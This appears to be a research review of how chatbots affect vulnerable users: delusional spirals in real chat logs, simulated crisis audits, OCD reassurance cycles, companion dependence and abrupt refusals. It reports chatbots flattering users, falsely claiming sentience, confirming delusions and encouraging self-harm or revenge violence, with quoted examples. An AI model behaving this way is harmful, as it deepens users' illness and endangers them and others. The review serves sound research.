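In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior. A language model then applied the codes to every message. Where the researchers knew which chatbot model was used, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

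Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of theirs, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. A chart in the same paper shows sycophancy at more than 70%, perhaps because it averages across users. Both sycophancy figures use a broad definition. One category covers summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do, and it applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages.

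Confident praise is more worrying. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Another predicted that the user would be interviewed, monitored, believed and then probably recruited. The chatbots had no grounds for these predictions. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and important.

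The chatbots were just as confident when making claims about themselves. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or being sentient. One wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." A user can ask a physicist to check a claim about physics, but may see the chatbot as the best authority on whether it is conscious.

The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. They responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, encouraging violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraging violence in only 16.7%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot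 suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge.

Self-selected logs like these record serious cases message by message, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. But they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because most participants came through journalists or a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. There was also no comparison group, so a chatbot may have praised users just as extravagantly in many conversations that did no harm. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and the language model's codes matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

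The logs can't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions either, but the order of the messages offers some evidence. Mehta and colleagues compared two statistical models on largely the same logs. The model in which the chatbot both echoed the user's delusions and influenced what the user wrote next fitted much better than the one in which it only echoed them. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

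The chatbot's messages had their most persistent influence on its own later messages. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Each of the other influences, such as the user's effect on the chatbot, raised the odds of a delusional message by about 30 to 50%. A chatbot that has accepted a delusion once may therefore keep accepting it to stay consistent with its earlier messages. Training a chatbot not to flatter users may not be enough if it can't also take back what it has already said.

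In this analysis, an unmeasured change, such as a developing manic episode, could have affected both sides of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only messages that endorsed delusions, and they say researchers still need to study the effect of corrections.

### The same crisis with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues controlled their conversations by simulating them. They collected 40 public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions and used them to create 30 fictional users. Each user had one of three delusions: that they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, that it was sentient, or that they had a spiritual mission. A language model played the users in 16-turn conversations, in which their distress rose from none to a crisis involving self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a wish to hurt others.

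Every fictional user also appeared in matched conversations with the same pattern of distress but no delusion. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Another language model judged whether each reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to professional or social support. Its safety scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

The table shows results for the chatbots without special instructions. The first column covers the delusional conversations as a whole, and the other two cover only the crisis phase.

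| Model | Replies that confirmed a delusion or let it pass | Crisis replies that pointed to support, no delusion | Crisis replies that pointed to support, with a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53–61% | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 53–61% | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53–61% | 29% | 6% |

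The two commercial models, Claude and GPT, did well in every respect. Delusions made the three weakest models much less likely to direct users to help. When distress rose in four equal steps, OLMo's rate of directing users to help fell from 37.2% to 8.3%.

The weaker models detected the distress but didn't act on it. When asked to rate it before replying, four of the models rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in 88 to 99% of the crisis messages with a delusion and 94 to 100% of those without.

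In one conversation with Qwen, a student who thinks the chatbot is sentient says he has stopped going to the dining hall. The model tells him this is "intention", not isolation. A few turns later he mentions hurting himself, and the model describes the injury as a boundary. By the end he is packing to leave for a remote place, and the model encourages him to go. No reply goes much further than the one before it, and the model never tells him to seek help.

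The researchers examined this pattern in 50 matched pairs of conversations. For each crisis message, they counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises. In delusional conversations, the more such replies there were in a row, the less often the models suggested seeking help (correlation −0.44). After four or more, the models suggested help 24% of the time, compared with 60% in conversations without a delusion. In the conversations without a delusion, accepting the user's premises was linked to slightly more suggestions of help, probably because believing someone who says they are desperate is a reason to get them support.

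Emotional validation didn't follow this pattern, because longer runs of it went with fewer suggestions of help to the same extent with and without a delusion (a correlation of about −0.33). Validation was therefore linked to less safe replies in both settings, but it can't explain why delusions made the models less safe. Accumulated acceptance of the user's premises could explain this, but the correlations combine six very different models, and a weak model may both accept premises and fail to suggest help without one causing the other.

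The strongest models can validate a user's emotions without agreeing with the user. In delusional conversations, 73 to 81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for Claude and GPT-5.5. In one conversation, a user who has been hurting herself refuses to call anyone because she wants only the chatbot to understand her. GPT-5.5 tells her, "I can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself." It then suggests that she start by telling a crisis line that she wants company and not advice.

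Claude was equally safe but colder. It scored 0.71 for dismissing emotions, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The main risk of being blunt with someone who has delusions is that they might leave after a cold reply. The study couldn't measure this because its fictional users stayed for all 16 turns whatever the chatbot said. It also left out delusions of persecution, in which fear is often strongest.

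### Which instructions helped

The researchers tried seven kinds of instruction on the four open models. Most had the model write an assessment or a recommendation before each reply. The table shows average scores in delusional conversations. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

| What the model did before replying | Delusion confirmation (0–2) | Harm enablement (0–2) | Crisis replies that pointed to support |
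|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.49 | 36% |
| Assessed distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 38% |
| Assessed distress and recommended a reply | 0.75 | 0.39 | 43% |
| Assessed delusion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Assessed delusion and recommended a reply | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Recommended a reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Followed a standing instruction to take care | 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 28% |

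Having the chatbot look for a delusion and then plan its reply worked best, and was the only method that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions specifically. Similarly, *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language made that language escalate less.

In *Lost in Delusion*, having models assess the user's distress made them less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but this benefit largely disappeared when the user had a delusion. The abstract overstates this result by saying that the assessment "backfires". In one case, a model correctly noted that a user had stopped eating and recommended a kind, non-judgmental reply, but then told him not to worry about physical hunger. Only 3.7% of the recommendations that followed a distress assessment mentioned anything related to delusion.

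Only the instruction to summarise the conversation made replies worse. The researchers suspect that the model repeated the delusion in its summary and then continued from there.

Even the best method made replies somewhat less validating and more dismissive of emotions, much as instructions to put accuracy first made other models colder. It also relies on the model detecting delusions, but OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages without a delusion. In one example, a woman wants to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother and feels that the doctors have given up. Llama labels this a spiritual delusion and starts questioning her belief, although she is a worried daughter having a family disagreement.

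### Real conversations replayed to newer models

Simulated users may not write like real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the real logs, using 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations, with 12,591 messages in total. Each model wrote a reply to each user message, and the researchers scored the reply for 16 behaviours. They then returned to the original conversation, so the new reply never affected later messages.

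Every model behaved better than the original chatbots on delusion, sycophancy and encouraging harm. This was partly inevitable, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, but in only 50.3% of replies when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The 50.3% figure is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Larger, newer or more deliberate models weren't consistently better.

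A model can also mostly avoid endorsing delusions but do little to discourage harm. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional behaviour, at about 13%, but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies the researchers checked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

When the researchers lengthened conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, chatbots' failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This fits the finding that accepted premises accumulate. It also means that tests with a single message probably make chatbots look safer than they are. As *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out, each reply can seem harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming more unwell.

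The excerpts come from very few people, and the users never saw the new replies. *DelusionEval* can therefore show which models endorse delusions less often, but not which replies would have helped.

### What a reply could sound like

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at four in the morning that his neighbours are sending threats through his radiator. He hasn't slept since Sunday, and he asks, "You believe me, don't you?"

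A chatbot might reply: "That sounds terrifying, and you must be exhausted. I don't believe your neighbours are sending threats through the radiator. Have you slept at all since Sunday? Are you safe right now? Have you thought about hurting yourself or anyone else?"

He answers, "So you think I'm mad." The chatbot could say, "I think you're frightened and badly short of sleep. We don't have to agree about the radiator tonight. Is there someone you trust who could be with you? I'd also like you to see a doctor today."

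The chatbot first acknowledges his fear without blaming the neighbours for it. "It must be terrifying to have neighbours like that" would sound just as kind but would endorse the delusion. The chatbot then states its disagreement once and moves on. Asking about sleep gives them a topic they don't disagree about, and lack of sleep can worsen both psychosis and mania. The safety question includes other people because he might decide to confront the neighbours. If he says he is about to, the chatbot should urge him to stay away from them and get emergency help.

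The chatbot should also avoid using his vocabulary. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a rater noticed that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently by using words similar to the user's. "Let's keep you safe from the signals tonight" would also reinforce the delusion while trying to redirect him.

It is unclear how firmly the chatbot should disagree. OpenAI's sample reply about aircraft stealing thoughts flatly rules out the belief, whereas the psychiatrists in acute care questioned beliefs only cautiously. One reason for a chatbot to be plainer than a psychiatrist is that users may take a neutral reply as approval and carry on for hundreds of messages. But bluntness is also riskier for a chatbot, because a user who feels insulted can leave, whereas a psychiatrist can see the patient again the next day. "I don't believe that" is a possible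 compromise, as it is clear but presents the disagreement as the chatbot's view.

A chatbot also needs good grounds for being firm. A radiator can't carry spoken threats from next door in the way he describes, but a woman who says her former partner is following her may well be right. The chatbot has no basis for calling that a delusion and should help her stay safe.

Replies to mania need a different opening, because the user may feel wonderful and have no fear to acknowledge. A woman who has slept three hours a night for a week might write that she is about to put her savings into an invention. The main danger is praise, especially the confident praise in the chat logs. A better reply would be: "I can see how exciting this is, but I can't promise it will succeed, and I'd hold off on spending any savings for now. Feeling full of energy on so little sleep can be a sign of mania, so please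 speak to a doctor today." This takes her excitement seriously without diagnosing her or endorsing the plan.

There is very little evidence about how chatbots affect people with mania. Two of Dohnány's co-authors work in UK mental health clinics and report seeing similar feedback loops in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Dohnány and colleagues also speculate that some patients' disorganised language could lead a chatbot to give unusual and harmful replies, because it differs so much from the chatbot's training text.

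No published trial appears to have compared different chatbot tones in people with psychosis or mania. Mehta and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to provoke long delusional episodes for an experiment. A trial supervised by clinicians could avoid this by comparing two replies that both decline to endorse the delusion and ask about safety, but one disagrees flatly and the other more cautiously. Researchers could then track whether patients given each reply kept talking, accepted help and became less certain of the belief over the following weeks.

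## Reassurance, attachment and dependence

A delusion can grow within one long conversation. Other harms develop over weeks, and they can come from kind, accurate and calming replies. No single reply looks wrong, and the user may feel better after each one.

### How reassurance keeps a fear going

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back, and they carry out rituals to relieve the distress. For some people the ritual is washing or checking. For others it is asking for reassurance, which is also common in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness. Suppose a man drives over a bump on his way home and can't shake off the thought that he hit a cyclist. The cycle might go like this:

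1. He takes the thought as a sign of real danger and feels responsible for it.
2. His anxiety rises, and he asks a chatbot whether he could have hit someone without noticing.
3. The chatbot replies that he would almost certainly have heard and felt it.
4. His anxiety falls. The relief makes him more likely to ask again the next time he has the thought.
5. The doubt returns in a new form, such as "What if my music was too loud?", and he goes back to the chatbot.

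According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance makes harm seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. But the relief is temporary, and in the long run reassurance stops people from finding out that what they fear doesn't happen. Someone who seeks reassurance from a chatbot may credit it for their calm and never discover that the fear would have faded without an answer.

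The chatbot's answer was probably right, so making it more accurate wouldn't break the cycle, and neither would changing how certain it sounds. People with OCD tend to ask more insistently when an answer doesn't feel certain enough, so a hedged answer would probably lead him to ask again. A flat "no" would relieve him more, but that relief would give him a stronger reason to come back for more reassurance.

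*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that chatbots remove the limits that other people place on this cycle. Relatives get tired of answering, friends push back and clinicians set boundaries. A chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and the user can reword the question until the answer fits the doubt exactly. A sycophantic chatbot may also accept the fear's premise and list unlikely ways it could be true.

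Indirect evidence supports this concern. When relatives take part in a patient's rituals, for example by answering the same question over and over, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well. But as Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether a chatbot's reassurance has the same effect.

### Limiting reassurance without being cold

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients deliberately face what triggers their fear and resist performing the ritual. The man might drive the same road again without turning round to check or asking anyone for reassurance. He predicts that something terrible will happen, or that he won't be able to bear the doubt, and then finds out that he was wrong. If an answer ends his uncertainty too early, he doesn't get the chance to learn this.

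Clinicians therefore limit the reassurance they give, but they can still be sympathetic. Asking for help in coping with a fear is different from asking someone to rule out the danger. A therapist might say, "This doubt is horrible, and I can see how badly you want an answer. We agreed that I wouldn't give you one, because it never lasts. What could you do for the next ten minutes while the doubt is still there?" This reply is warm but doesn't give in to the request. "You've already asked me that" would also withhold reassurance, but it is cold, and the treatment doesn't require coldness.

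*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* found that significantly fewer people with health anxiety than with OCD reported seeking support. A frightened person may therefore ask a chatbot only medical questions, and the chatbot may have to offer support without being asked.

The therapist can refuse to answer because the patient agreed to the rule beforehand. Zaboski and colleagues suggest building up to it in steps. A patient might start by allowing himself one question with no rewording, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without it. He could also add a standing instruction to his settings that tells the chatbot to decline repeated requests for reassurance. Models don't always follow such instructions, and he can open a new conversation without them. He might also start repeatedly checking that the instruction still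 works, which would be a new ritual. None of these steps has trial evidence yet.

Without an agreement, a chatbot should normally answer the first time. Someone who asks whether a changing mole needs a doctor's attention should be told "yes", and Zaboski and colleagues point out that never answering is not good for people either. Their most useful clue to whether someone is seeking reassurance is how the person knows when to stop. Someone planning a task stops when the plan is finished, whereas someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. After the man's fifth rewording, a chatbot could say, "I've answered this a few times, and the doubt keeps coming back. I don't think another answer would help for long. Would you like to try waiting ten minutes before deciding whether to ask again?"

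### An audit with 30 simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests how chatbots respond to different vulnerabilities across five conditions, including OCD. The method is called SIM-VAIL, where VAIL stands for "Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loop", a conversation in which supportive replies strengthen the thoughts or habits that keep a person unwell.

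The researchers paired each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with each of six intents. Insecure attachment here means a strong fear of abandonment and a need for repeated reassurance. The simulated users wanted the chatbot to do one of the following:

- confirm a belief
- give reassurance that would let them avoid something
- become someone they could depend on
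- play down their symptoms
- permit or help with a risky action
- treat their suffering or extreme state as something admirable.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 user profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), and Sonnet scored the individual turns.

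Scores were highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. Among the intents, scores were highest when users glorified their state, sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky, and lowest when users wanted reassurance.

A ten-turn test is poorly suited to detecting the reassurance cycle, so the low scores for OCD and reassurance may not contradict the theory. An answer that looks harmless the first time becomes harmful if the person asks again every day for a month. OCD conversations did become more concerning when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan.

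Average scores also differed a lot between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Because a Claude model had judged another Claude model, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the original test.

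Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Risk typically stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Some of the increase comes from the study's design, because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure.

The researchers then tested whether one better reply could change what followed. They took the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for the five further turns they tested. The difference was modest, apparently about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Replacing the user's previous message with a calmer one also made the chatbot's reply safer. These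 results fit the evidence from delusional chat logs that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. They also suggest that correcting the chatbot's replies early is worthwhile even if the user doesn't change.

### Why the same kind reply can help one user and harm another

The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents, and the chatbots' behaviour towards them was significantly less concerning. The effect of an intent depended on the user's vulnerability, so researchers can't rate a style of reply as safe without knowing who receives it.

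The table gives invented examples of what could happen when a chatbot writes, "Trust your instincts. I'm always here if you need me."

| User | What the reply could strengthen |
|---|---|
| A healthy adult choosing between two flats | Confidence in a reasonable choice |
| A person with mania who is about to spend their savings | Overconfidence and urgency |
| A person with psychosis who suspects their colleagues | The belief that the suspicion is knowledge |
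| A person with depression who avoids friends so as not to burden them | Withdrawal from friends |
| A person with OCD who feels that the door may be unlocked | The urge to check, or to ask again |
| A person who fears that everyone will leave them | Reliance on the chatbot |

The audit didn't send identical replies to different users, so it supports this idea only indirectly. The chatbots may have written worse replies to the vulnerable users, the judge may have scored similar replies more harshly because of the information it had about those users, or both.

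The simulated users were fairly convincing. Clinicians who rated 488 exchanges thought that 44% read as genuine and another 36% as broadly plausible. The clinicians' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated only moderately with the automated judge's (0.49), and less with one another's (0.41). But simulated users can't get better or worse, and these were trying to make the chatbot fail, which few real users do.

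All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current chatbots. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the safeguards that companies may add to their apps. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Trials with real people can show whether a warmer manner makes users more dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

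After adjustment for how long people talked, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than users of text. The gap in dependence was larger for the engaging voice than for the neutral one, but still only about a tenth of a point on what was apparently a five-point scale. The warmer-sounding voice therefore didn't make people more dependent on average. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

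These comparisons are between randomly assigned groups, so they come closer to showing cause and effect than the study's other results. However, people talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 by text. Because the voice affected how long people talked, adjusting for time can distort the estimate of its effect.

The voices' advantages disappeared among heavy users. With longer daily use, people with the neutral voice spent less time with others and showed more signs of compulsive use than people using text. Across all the groups, those who talked to ChatGPT longest were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The results about heavy use are correlational because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

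Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly over the four-week study, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. Holidays or the season could have caused both.

### A trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", as other researchers have done to separate warmth from sycophancy. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in a growing friendship, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

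The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five levels. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional and personal matters and half about UK politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
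|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

The researchers chose who got which version, so all these differences are causal. After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

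The appeal of the warmer versions faded too. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cool ones. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose most with the warm versions, largely in the final week.

Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire scores, not a diagnosis, and many people who showed it may have had no trouble stopping.

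People became most attached to chatbots with a moderate level of relationship-seeking. Attachment dropped at the highest level, which people seemed to find off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the peak. Making a chatbot at the highest level slightly less effusive could therefore increase attachment.

Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of the chatbot's relationship-seeking manner. They also left people's emotional health slightly worse than political conversations did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who had emotional conversations for a month were no worse off, while those who talked about politics had improved. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that emotional conversations may have taken the place of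 something more useful rather than harmed people directly.

The trial can't show that ordinary kindness creates attachment. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" is warm without implying a shared past or a friendship. The adjustment also changed how agreeable the model was, so some of the attachment may come from agreement. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a range slightly wider than the trial's.

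### What agreement does to other relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues separated agreement from tone in their three-week study of personal dilemmas. People who used the agreeing chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they didn't spend less time with other people.

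A separate experiment suggests how this might happen. After one conversation with an agreeing chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. The effects were small and the participants were ordinary US adults, but the chatbot's agreement caused the effects, not a friendlier tone.

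### A year with a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer users an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with these companions, describes people who share a problem, receive support and return with the next one. This resembles the reassurance cycle, although these users often want comfort or advice rather than certainty. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

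*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. The paper linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less time with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

These links may not be causal. Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being only through continued use. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't return.

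Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, which the study measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use didn't predict less connection. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. One of them, Elizabeth Dunn, says in the Association for Psychological Science article *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that it is intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier.

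People with few friends may be at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. But the low well-being may have come first, since unhappy people with few friends have more reason to seek that support.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with an AI. They concluded that a companion tends to intensify a person's existing emotional state, so similar companions helped some people and harmed others. Interviews can't establish this, but it matches the pattern in the SIM-VAIL audit. It also means an average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people, including the deaths of some companion-app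 users.

### How far warm companions relieve loneliness

Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they did so about as well as interacting with another person. An earlier version of the paper proposed that feeling heard matters more than how capable the chatbot is. If that is right, a brusque chatbot would lose much of the benefit.

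UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, they chatted daily with a supportive AI friend called Sam, texted another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end of the two weeks. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

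Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people also need to give support, and students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam. The trial doesn't show that Sam made anyone lonelier. Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for an isolated older person.

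In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. After three weeks, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, but the study didn't assign people to see it that way, so the difference may have other causes. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

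Together, the trials suggest that a few minutes a day with a warm chatbot does most adults little harm and little lasting good. They are weaker evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours because they have nobody else.

### When a user asks the chatbot to be a friend or therapist

The roles a chatbot agrees to take on may also affect how dependent a person becomes on it. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, tested this with gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that can speak. They wrote 38 scripts about problems such as depression, bereavement and suicidal thoughts. In each, the user gradually disclosed more, said they had told no one else, and finally made a request such as "check in on me every day" or "be my therapist". The model responded to each script twice, once in speech and once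 in text.

The chatbot accepted the role in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Its wording became warmer throughout the conversation, but it made hardly any such commitments until the user began to treat it as special, and it made most of them only when the user asked. It therefore failed mainly by deferring to the user, and a chatbot could stay warm while declining the role.

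The voice itself did not get warmer at that point. Compared with the first three replies, the last was about four and a half seconds shorter, and the voice was faster, lower and quieter. A user might hear this as the chatbot losing interest just after they had asked for closeness. But the early messages were requests for information, which call for longer answers, so the change may have had little to do with the emotional request.

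The user's voice was also synthetic, some problems had only three scripts, and a language model judged the replies from transcripts. Kim and colleagues note that many of the replies also suggested other help or hedged, so accepting the role didn't always mean offering to replace people.

A chatbot that can't start a conversation also makes a false promise if it agrees to check in every day. It could say instead, "I'm really glad you told someone. I can't check in on you, so please don't wait for me to. Who could ring you tomorrow? I can help you work out what to say to them." This reply is warm and leaves no doubt that the chatbot won't check in, which is what the user most needs to know.

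### Would a cooler tone reduce dependence or drive people away?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a cooler manner reduced attachment without driving people away. About 91% of participants stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between versions. People found the cooler chatbots just as helpful and liked them better over time. In *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 people in the US rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable and less trustworthy than chatbots that didn't.

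These participants had been recruited for research, and those in Kirk's study were paid to return. Outside a study, a lonely person can switch from a cold chatbot to a companion app that offers to be their girlfriend. In the trial of an activity coach, more people dropped out during the weeks when the coach was unempathetic, although that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Coldness can harm even people who keep using the chatbot. At the end of Kirk's trial, people could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions. The coldest version did no more for people's mental health or loneliness than the warmer ones. The neutral voice in the MIT and OpenAI study did not protect heavy users either.

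A developer who wants to limit dependence therefore has better options than making every reply colder. The chatbot could stop claiming feelings and experiences it has no evidence of having, decline to act as a user's only confidant, agree less readily, and detect when someone keeps returning with the same fear. It could do all of this and remain just as kind to a person who has just said that they are frightened or alone.

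## Refusals, scripted reassurance and changes in default tone

Some safety measures can make a chatbot turn cold, even though no one chose a cold tone for it. A model that has answered kindly for weeks may suddenly write "I can't continue this conversation" and give the number of a crisis line, perhaps just after the user has disclosed something they had never told anyone.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the possible damage. The idea is that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm can leave a distressed person feeling rejected and alone, which may increase the physical danger. Users do describe such messages as awkward, arbitrary or unsettling, but the link to physical danger is still a hypothesis.

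### How users and professionals rated refusals

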